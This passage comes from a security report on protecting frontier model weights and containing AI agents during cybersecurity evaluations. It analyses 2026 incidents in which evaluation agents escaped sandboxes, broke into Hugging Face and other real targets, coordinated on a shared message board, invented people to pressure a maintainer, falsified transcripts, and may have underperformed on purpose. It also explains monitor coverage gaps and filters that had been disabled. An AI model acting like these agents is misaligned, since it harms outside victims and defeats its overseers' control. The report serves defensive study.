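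Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators send questions and read the answers. At AL2, they get partial access to the model's workings, such as the probability of each token, or may train the model further on their own data. At AL3, they have full access to the model, including its weights. The study's Access-Risk Matrix rates what each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives the ratings for six of the eight risks, leaving out attempts to bypass a model's safety training and harmful use of its abilities. A dash means the study gives no rating.

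| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium | High |
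| Settings and system instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and their credentials | – | – | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The top row is rated medium for theft because even evaluators who can only ask the model questions could collect enough answers to train an imitation of it. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall.

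The ratings are workshop participants' judgements, and the study calls them indicative. They can help a developer decide which tests to run before giving an evaluator a certain kind of access, but they are not probabilities, so a developer cannot multiply them along a pathway as it can with RAND's scores. A tester should treat a dash as an open question, because some of the dashes are hard to accept. The row for connected tools covers API keys but has no rating for stolen logins, even though the same study lists that risk for those tools elsewhere and the contractors used a stolen key in April. There is also no rating for read access that outlasts the job, although an evaluator's forgotten account could expose the weights for months.

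Limiting how long access lasts can reduce the risk more than limiting the number of evaluators. Suppose a developer gives accounts to 50 people at five firms, and each account has a 1 per cent chance a year of being compromised. If the accounts stay open all year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 40 per cent. Dropping four of the firms would cut this to about 10 per cent, but would also remove most of the independent testing. Keeping all five firms and closing every account after six weeks would cut it to about 6 per cent. These figures assume that accounts are compromised independently, which is optimistic if the firms share a supplier.

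Hurel and colleagues recommend that accounts expire automatically. Developers can easily test this by trying every old login and key the day after an evaluation ends. The paper also recommends that developers assess an evaluator's own security before granting access, and set up environments from which nobody can export files. A red team can test such an environment by trying to export a decoy file. It should also test whether the model itself can get out, since OpenAI's agents got out of their evaluation environment in July 2026.

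An environment that blocks exports does the most to ease the conflict between access and security, because evaluators can study the weights but cannot take them. But the developer owns the machines and can watch the evaluators work, so it may learn which tests they are planning and prepare the model for them. One remedy is to send the session records to security staff who do not help build the model, and to let the evaluators check who has opened the records.

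A developer can instead give outside evaluators a copy of the model and rely on a contract to protect it. Meta did roughly this in February 2023, when it gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A contract can require evaluators to destroy their copies, but the developer cannot reliably test whether they have.

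## Testing with AI agents as the attackers

A model can leave an evaluator's computers even if everyone who works there is honest. The most capable models now work as agents. Given a goal, an agent runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step, often for many hours without human help. An agent that can break into computer systems is useful for testing a developer's defences, but it could also attack the developer from inside the company.

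Agents were already skilled enough for this in spring 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes its results for a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which broke through one network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. An agent can try again immediately, and even at three in ten, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time.

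### Three unplanned tests of containment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in cybersecurity evaluations had attacked outsiders. The incidents were unplanned but realistic tests of containment, with real barriers and staff who had no warning. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

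| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | May to July 2026 | From January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents in contact, 700 of them in the main attack | Seven runs in four incidents | Ten of 122 runs |
| What failed | A shared service gave agents a way out of a closed environment | A connection that should have been closed was open | Internet access was deliberate, but nobody watched its use live |
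| Who noticed | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI's security monitoring led to the cause | Anthropic, in a later search of its records | AISI's general security monitoring |

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure whether its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without direct internet access and without the safeguards applied to the models customers use. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Many agents shared this service, and it could contact the internet, so agents used it to exchange messages and to get out of the sandbox.

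OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May and the first internet access through the service to 26 May. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package service, responders found that an intruder had administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the service and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again early the next day.

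Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, using previously unknown flaws and login details already exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, from a separate attack on its internal systems. Staff connected that attack to the break-in on 20 July, 55 days after agents had first reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring had worked at least twice before the break-in, so more alarms alone would not have solved the problem. In June, responders recognised that agents were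 using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network, but let the run continue. In July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answers they needed, but assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had not implemented. A threat model based on thieves and spies would probably not have included an attack on another company for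 the sake of a test score. The investigators had six days on site and relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts are estimates.

AI-based detection flagged the attack on Hugging Face, but according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, commercial models then refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, which it ran on its own machines. A control group at another company can check for this problem in an afternoon by giving defenders the logs of an old exercise and the AI tools they would use in an emergency.

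OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found three incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out of their environments.

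In one of these incidents, the exercise's invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

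In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its earlier search had missed. The attack took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR's planned investigation. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A developer that finds nothing in its first search should therefore check which records the search left out.

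Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to mistake the real internet for part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting a false statement in the instructions would therefore have only partly fixed the problem.

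AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. By AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

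The difference between models persisted in later tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. An environment that contained one model may therefore not contain the next.

### Checking containment before an evaluation

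Anthropic spent part of the spring strengthening security across the company but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic also follows these practices internally.

By default, evaluators should run cybersecurity evaluations in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and verify this before every evaluation. These precautions address the failure at Irregular. Simply trying to contact an outside server from the sandbox could have exposed that failure. If the attempt fails, the evaluator should repeat it from a machine with internet access, in case the server was switched off.

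OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection either, so evaluators also need to list every service the sandbox can reach and everything those services can reach. OpenAI has since removed the package service from the environment. For evaluations that need the internet, AISI will now require a specific justification, and Anthropic wants to know first whether the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

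The second practice is to have the model try to escape the sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet access, and the trial ideally runs inside a second sandbox. This practice addresses the failure at OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox but had not found the flaws in the package service.

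A short trial can easily miss a rare escape. If one run in 1,000 finds a way out, 20 trial runs have a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, but an evaluation of 5,000 runs has a 99 per cent chance of at least one escape. The evaluator would need about 3,000 trial runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the route before the evaluation begins. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length. Separate trial runs also understate what agents can do when they pool their discoveries, so some trials should let agents exchange notes through a channel that the evaluators record.

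Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to succeed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. But AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so this check removes only one of several causes. It can also be hard to do, because a task that nobody has solved may still be solvable. For those tasks, evaluators can accept a report that the task looks impossible as a valid answer.

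Every prompt should also define the test's scope by naming the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because its own prompts had made a claim about the environment that turned out to be false. None of those prompts had stated which systems were in scope. AISI also had not told its agents to leave real people alone.

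The evidence that written limits restrain a model is mixed. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had attacked the company with the matching name, but it did so much less often in replays that included signs that nobody had authorised the attack. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking after learning that its target was a real person outside the test. A written scope is still useful because a monitor needs something to compare the model's actions with.

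That monitor should run throughout the evaluation and cover the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run leaves the agreed scope, the monitor should end it and alert a person. All three organisations lacked such monitoring. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, AISI relied on general security monitoring, and OpenAI had not applied its existing monitoring of models' reasoning to these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using lessons from the same incident.

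Monitors that depend on a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type that reviews reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An evaluator should have at least one alarm that depends only on network records, which are the same whatever the model writes.

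Someone must also have the authority to act on an alarm. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer can test this rule by having an agent take a harmless, prearranged action outside its scope at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then recording when the alarm goes off, when responders decide what to do, and when the run stops.

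Researchers and developers disagree about how much of the problem such controls can solve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents. Both may be right, since Anthropic's models used an open connection, while OpenAI's found unknown flaws in a closed environment.

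Training a model to stay within bounds reduces how often it tries to leave them, but a large evaluation gives it many chances to try. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The scenario was meant to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower. Still, a developer that runs thousands of cybersecurity tests should expect some attempts and build a sandbox that can contain them.

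### Using the developer's own models as a red team

The abilities that make agents hard to contain also make them good at finding security flaws. Anthropic has its unreleased models attack the software that isolates its sandboxes, so that engineers can fix the flaws the models find. OpenAI is developing tools that will let its models continuously test its research systems. It argues that production systems change fast, and that several unrelated changes over a few days can combine into an unintended gap. A yearly exercise would miss any gap that opened and closed between exercises.

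On live systems, AI agents can check every night that a fixed list of security rules still holds, for instance that no evaluation machine can reach the internet and that no single account can read the weights. For each rule, an agent makes one permitted attempt to break it and reports the result. Open-ended attacks belong on a replica with decoy weights and no outside connection. If an agent finds a promising route there, a human tester can check whether the live system has the same weakness, without taking the attack any further.

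The summer's incidents suggest several rules for the replica. Each agent should have its own login, valid only for that run, because OpenAI's agents built their first message board using a login they all shared. Network controls that the agents cannot change should enforce the boundary. If the agents need to work together, the control group can give them a recorded channel. The control group should also be able to stop every agent at once, and should test this before the exercise begins. The safest default is for the run to end automatically if nobody answers an alarm.

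The records must also be beyond the agents' reach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. Whichever is right, a developer should compare an agent's account of an attack with records from the machines it attacked.

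Cleaning up after an exercise matters more with AI agents than with human testers. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. After each exercise, the control group should therefore cancel every login and key that the agents touched and rebuild the replica from a clean copy. Deleting only the files listed in the agents' reports would leave behind anything they failed to mention.

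A model with its usual safeguards may refuse to attack anything, but removing them makes it more likely to go beyond what the test permits. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public products could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That result doesn't show how well the restrained model would attack systems it had permission to attack. A developer could start with the restrained version, see how many known weaknesses it finds, and remove safeguards only if it misses too many.

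Anthropic's advice to confirm that a task is solvable is hard to apply here, because the developer hopes its red team's task is impossible. If the defences are good, the agents will spend days on a goal they cannot reach, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. The instructions should therefore treat "no route found" as a full success, and the run should have a fixed end.

The control group can estimate how reliable such a result is by first planting flaws in the replica. If the agents find seven of ten planted flaws, they miss about three in ten of that kind, so a report of no further flaws is only moderately reassuring. The planted flaws should vary in type and difficulty, since agents that find every outdated program may still overlook a misconfigured permission.

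### What agents cover and what they miss

Agents are most useful when a test needs many attempts. They can try every account against every server, repeat all of this after each change, and retest a repair the same afternoon. They can also combine small weaknesses that a person would record separately and forget. Suppose 700 agents, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, each work for 24 hours. That is 420 working weeks of 40 hours, seven times what five people would work in a 12-week bank test.

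AI agents can partly make up for the shortage of testers who can imitate a state attacker. They can supply some of the breadth of a large operation and may find unknown flaws that a small contractor would miss. However, an hour of an agent's work is not necessarily as useful as an hour of a person's, and hundreds of agents duplicate a lot of work, which some of OpenAI's agents complained about on their message board.

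AI agents cannot enter a building, so they would not have found the recorder behind the conference-room television at OpenAI, or shown whether a guard challenges a stranger who follows an employee through a door. People still have to test locks, visitor procedures, discarded equipment and the rooms where researchers talk.

Recruiting staff is also a task for people, although agents can do part of it. The invented identities in AISI's case show that an agent can try to manipulate someone in writing, but it cannot meet with an engineer over several months, learn about a debt or a grievance, and judge when to make an offer. A developer also should not let agents deceive its employees unsupervised, because an agent may pick a lie that the control group would have forbidden. If an exercise needs fake emails, an agent can draft them and a person can decide which to send.

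Agents can work for many hours, but that doesn't make them good at imitating a patient attacker. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI's agents were active enough to crash the package service. Agents this noisy imitate a patient spy as poorly as a hurried human team does. To imitate the spy better, the control group can limit an agent to one action a week for three months, keep its notes between sessions, and check whether anyone connects the twelve or so small events. The exercise would use very little computing power, but it would still take three months.

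## What a successful or failed attack proves

When a red team copies a decoy out of a protected network, the developer knows that the pathway is open. When the team fails, the pathway may be closed, or the team may have missed a way through. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, says that the field has no good way to show from first principles that a system is secure, and that it advances mainly when people find new weaknesses and fix them (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A test that finds no weaknesses is therefore hard to interpret, so the developer needs a detailed record of what happened.

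### What to record

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | The steps the red team got past, the one where it stopped, and those it never reached | Counting untried steps as defended |
| Time to detect | From the red team's first action until a defender recognises an attack | Stopping the clock at the first automatic alert |
| Time to contain | From detection until the red team has no way left to make progress | Stopping the clock when defenders close the first account |
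| Effort spent | Working days, money, computing power and every leg-up from the control group | Leaving out the leg-ups |
| Stopping barrier | The control or person that ended the attack, with the evidence | Naming a barrier when the team ran out of time |

In a hypothetical exercise, the red team sends its first fake email on day 0 and has an engineer's login by day 8. An automatic alert goes off on day 11, but nobody opens it. The team reads the decoy on day 13. On day 15 an analyst recognises the attack and closes the engineer's account within an hour. By then the team has created a second access key, which the defenders find and cancel on day 18.

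The security manager could truthfully report that staff closed the account within an hour of spotting the attack. By the table's definitions, however, detection took 15 days and containment took three more. The team had reached the decoy two days before anyone recognised the attack.

If the defenders never detect the red team, the control group should record the time to detect as longer than the exercise, for example "more than 84 days". If a developer's defenders catch the red team after two, three and four days in three exercises but never in a fourth, an average detection time of three days leaves out the fourth exercise, which should worry the company most.

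Real intruders can also stay far longer than any test lasts. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software company's updates and used it to install malware in more than 200 organisations. The malware did nothing for about two weeks before it contacted its controllers. Investigators estimated that the group had undetected access for about 14 months.

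Detection times also depend on how hard the red team tried to hide. Nevo has heard companies say that testers always get in but that staff always catch them. Testers judged only on whether they get in have little reason to hide, so catching them is weak evidence that staff would catch a spy. Nevo thinks companies should tie part of testers' pay to success and reward them for staying undetected.

### What one success proves

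A successful attack proves that an attacker with the red team's abilities and starting point could have used the pathway at that time. A stronger attacker almost certainly could have used it too.

One success is poor evidence of how often the attack would work. A team could succeed on its first attempt even if the attack worked only 5 per cent of the time. This uncertainty matters less for the theft of model weights, because a thief has to succeed only once.

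Managers may object that a real attacker would not have had the login or network diagram that the control group supplied. Nevo answers that the team received these privileges only because the company thought a capable attacker could get them, so the company cannot later cite them to dismiss the result. This answer holds only if the privileges were realistic. Before the exercise, when nobody has a result to defend, the control group should write down which class of attacker could obtain each privilege and how.

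### Five failed attempts

Suppose a red team tries the same pathway five times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of five failures is (1 − *p*)^5. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make five failures less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent, so the test rules out only values of *p* above that.

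Five failures in five attempts are still compatible with an attack that works about 45 per cent of the time, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. An attacker with that success rate who also tried five times would get in at least once 95 per cent of the time.

The true rate may be well below the bound. It could be zero, and even at 13 per cent, all five attempts would fail about half the time. More failures lower the bound slowly. It is 26 per cent after ten failures and 14 per cent after 20, and it drops below 5 per cent only after 59, which is more full attempts to steal a model's weights than any human red team will make.

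Real attempts are also rarely independent, because the same people make them with the same tools, often in the same month. If they do not know that a second cloud provider holds a copy of the weights, they will miss it in all five attempts. The five attempts then count as one, for which the upper bound is 95 per cent. Defenders may also become more alert after the first attempt, which can make later ones harder than a thief's first try would be. On the other hand, a team that learns from each failure makes better attempts, so its fifth failure is stronger evidence than its first.

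AI agents can make hundreds of attempts overnight. If 500 attempts all failed, the formula would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.6 per cent. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and copies of one model share its blind spots. Some failures may also be deliberate. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that models may recognise an evaluation and underperform.

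*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a related problem in an Anthropic safety experiment, where Claude was willing to improve known ways of making a model misbehave but would not invent new ones. Anthropic learned this three days later, when someone read the notebook. The control group should read enough of an agent's transcript to confirm that it attempted the attack before counting its failure as evidence.

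### How much a clean test should reassure

The upper bound doesn't account for what the developer believed before the test, but a second calculation, using Bayes' rule, does. Suppose the security team thinks a pathway is 50 per cent likely to be open, and the planned test would find an open pathway 60 per cent of the time. Of 100 such pathways, 50 are open and the test finds 30 of them. The other 20 come back clean, along with the 50 closed pathways. After a clean test, the chance that the pathway is open is therefore 20 in 70, or about 29 per cent.

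Different starting assumptions give very different answers. The table shows the chance that a pathway is still open after a clean test.

| Chance it was open beforehand | Test finds 20% of open pathways | Test finds 60% | Test finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 62% | 29% |

The calculation assumes that the pathway is either open or closed throughout the test, and that the test never reports a closed pathway as open. The second assumption is safe if the red team has to produce the decoy. The starting 50 per cent is a judgement, and so is the 60 per cent unless the developer has measured it with planted flaws. Even a measured rate is rough, because finding seven of ten planted flaws is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. That range would put the chance that the pathway is still open between 39 and 6 per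 cent.

A second clean test would lower the 29 per cent to 14 per cent only if it had an independent 60 per cent chance of finding an open pathway. If the same team used the same methods and would miss whatever it missed before, the figure would stay at 29 per cent. Money for a second test is therefore better spent on a different team.

Failed attacks on pathways a developer has prepared for are also poor evidence about its security on other pathways. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Showing that all eight are under control would be good evidence about unlisted dangers only if nobody had designed the defences with those eight in mind. If a red team fails on ten pathways that a developer has spent a year closing, the result reflects that year of work, and an eleventh pathway may be much less secure.

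### Stronger attackers

The 60 per cent applies only to the kind of attacker the red team can imitate. Suppose a team would find 60 per cent of the pathways open to a criminal gang but only 10 per cent of those that need a state's skills. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a gang has a way in falls from 50 to 29 per cent, but the chance that a state has one falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. A red team therefore cannot certify that a system is safe from attackers stronger than itself. Nevo gives the extreme example of a company that lets somebody try to hack it for 30 minutes and concludes that it is secure for the next five years.

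An assumed-breach test partly solves the problem. Nevo suggests giving the testers perhaps three cards, in addition to logins and information about the defences. Each card lets them declare that they have beaten one difficult system, as a state could with a zero-day (a software flaw nobody has reported). The control group should record how many cards the team plays, because a team that reaches the weights without playing any has found a much worse weakness than a team that needs all three.

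The chance that a whole attack succeeds is the chance of gaining the starting access multiplied by the chance of getting from there to the weights. A state's chance of gaining an engineer's account may be unknown, but it cannot be more than 100 per cent. So if a state starting with that account would reach the weights one time in ten, any attack through such an account succeeds at most one time in ten. A failed attack from an assumed breach is therefore better evidence of security than a failed attack from outside, where the testers may never have reached the inner defences.

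This ceiling has two limits. It does not apply to routes that avoid the account, such as a tampered software package that runs directly on the servers holding the weights. The testers also have to carry out the rest of the attack with their own skills. If they start with a state's access but hide no better than ordinary contractors, the defenders may catch them at a point where a state would have gone undetected.

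### Eleven months of silence

Developers also cannot conclude from months without an alarm between tests that nobody has attacked, because the alarm may have been off. The biological-weapons filters on the platforms that Anthropic's data-labelling vendors used, for example, had been switched off. Those filters guarded against misuse rather than theft, but a theft alarm can fail in the same way.

Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from those platforms, about 133 million exchanges in all. The setting that turned off the filters was meant only for internal use, and it also turned off the logging of flagged messages. The log for this traffic would therefore have been empty even if many workers had asked about weapons.

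If an alarm cannot go off, its silence should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of a problem. More often, a developer is unsure whether an alarm works. Suppose misuse is 50 per cent likely, a working alarm would certainly catch it eventually, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the alarm is disconnected. Continued silence can then lower the estimated chance of misuse to about 9 per cent but no further, because a disconnected alarm stays silent however long the misuse continues. Someone would have to test the alarm to lower the estimate further.

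Anthropic could search for misuse afterwards because it had kept the raw transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts from outside its own teams and deliberate red-teaming, plus 30 chosen at random from the 378 that came from vendors' red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse in either set. Because the 30 were chosen at random, the five-attempts calculation fits them much better than it fits attacks. It gives an upper bound of about 9 per cent, so some 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. The vendors' transcripts deserve the attention because a malicious person could probably have got in as a vendor's red-teamer, a job in which dangerous questions look normal.

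Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low, and wrote that it now saw an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is reasonable, and the same August report contained more examples of such issues. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that misconfigured filters had, for several model generations, removed none of the research transcripts they were meant to keep out of its training data. Anthropic found the fault while investigating a recent model's odd behaviour.

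In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### Testing the alarm

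The simplest test is a harmless message that the filters should both block and record. It has to be sent from every source of traffic. Anthropic's filters could have passed this test every day on traffic from customers while doing nothing to traffic from vendors.

A second check, which doesn't require an attack, is a program that compares each day how many messages the models received from each source with how many the filter examined. It would have shown that the filter examined no messages from the vendors' platforms. Developers usually set alarms for too many flags, but they also need one for too few. Anthropic's later search flagged 1,197 transcripts over about eleven months, or roughly 25 a week. If the live filter would have flagged at anything like that rate, a single week without a flag from the vendors should have prompted someone to investigate.

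An alarm may also work but cover very little activity. According to the security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal AI use covered all of some kinds of traffic, 25 per cent of others, and only 0.2 per cent of one large category. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in that category. If a monitor has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of examining each step of an attack, it has an 18 per cent chance of examining at least one step of a 100-step attack. The attack would need nearly 350 steps for that chance to reach 50 per cent.

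Once the monitor examines an attack, it has to recognise it, and the case has to reach a human reviewer. Anthropic uses a second stage to filter out false alarms, and staff review about 50 cases a week. thezvi notes that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of Anthropic's evaluations it also discarded most of the real ones. Suppose the first monitor recognises 90 per cent of the attacks it examines and the second stage keeps 40 per cent of those. A developer that tested only the first monitor would report a detection rate of 90 per cent. But the 100-step attack has only an 18 per cent chance of being examined, so the chance that it reaches a reviewer is 18 per cent × 90 per cent × 40 per cent, or about 6.5 per cent.

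Testers should therefore follow a planted event through to the person who has to act on it. If nobody acts, the records should show whether the alarm failed to go off or staff ignored it. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, raised this issue in a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its evaluation incidents. It asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic had not answered this the first time.

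A red team can also attack a developer's monitoring. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. This at first reassured thezvi, but he changed his mind because it meant Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

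The scope of such a test is easy to overstate. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026 and corrected it three days later to clarify that red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

### How quickly results go out of date

A clean result describes the system as it was during the test. Suppose that each week there is a 2 per cent chance that some change, such as a new supplier account or a copied file, opens the tested pathway, and that nothing closes it again. The chance that the pathway is open, which was 29 per cent in the earlier calculation, returns to 50 per cent after about 18 weeks and reaches about 75 per cent after a year. With a weekly chance of 0.5 per cent, the return to 50 per cent takes about 71 weeks. A developer can estimate its own rate by counting how often its past changes have weakened a control on the pathway.

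Attackers' AI tools also improve, so a red team that failed in spring may succeed in winter against an unchanged system. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, matching or exceeding Mythos 5 across its internal tests. RAND's scale gives each class of attacker a fixed budget, but a million dollars buys a more capable operation each year.

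It is therefore better to let a clean result lapse whenever one of its conditions changes: the location of the weights, the people who can reach them, a control on the pathway, or the tools available to the attacker. A fixed expiry date is a cruder rule, but it is still useful as a backstop for changes that nobody reports. The developer does not always have to repeat the whole exercise when a result lapses. If only an alarm has changed, spending an afternoon triggering it may be enough.

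Improvements also make old results unreliable. By 31 August Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The system METR tested in February and March has therefore changed, and the newly monitored traffic needs its own test.

Findings from successful attacks should not lapse in the same way. If a red team got through in March, the developer should treat the pathway as open until a retest shows otherwise, even if engineers have since replaced half the system. Treating a closed pathway as open wastes some work, while the opposite mistake could let an attacker steal the developer's model weights.

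## What published tests and reviews have found

Very few results of security tests on frontier developers are public. The companies say they hire red teams and auditors, but they rarely say how far an attacker got or how long the defenders took to notice. Outsiders have to work from leaked ratings, the companies' own accounts and reviews of published documents. Government agencies and bank regulators publish more about the weaknesses they find in the organisations they test, and some of those weaknesses probably exist at AI developers too.

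### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The press accounts do not specify who carried out the assessments, when, which systems they covered, or whether they included attacks on those systems.

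It is hard to know what "just below SL3" means without knowing the assessment method. An assessor who used RAND's list of 262 controls could give that rating to a company that lacked ten of them. The gap would be serious if those ten included the limit on outgoing data, but might be small if they all concerned record-keeping. A rating based on a red-team exercise would be stronger evidence, because the exercise would show how attackers of roughly OC3 strength had fared.

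Some coverage also makes the rating sound worse than it was. The summary under Free Press Journal's headline puts both companies below SL3, but the article itself says "at or below".

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, supported the rating on the record. She told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Her comment makes the report more credible because a named expert has a reputation to lose. But she could have relied on the same assessments, so it may not be a second measurement.

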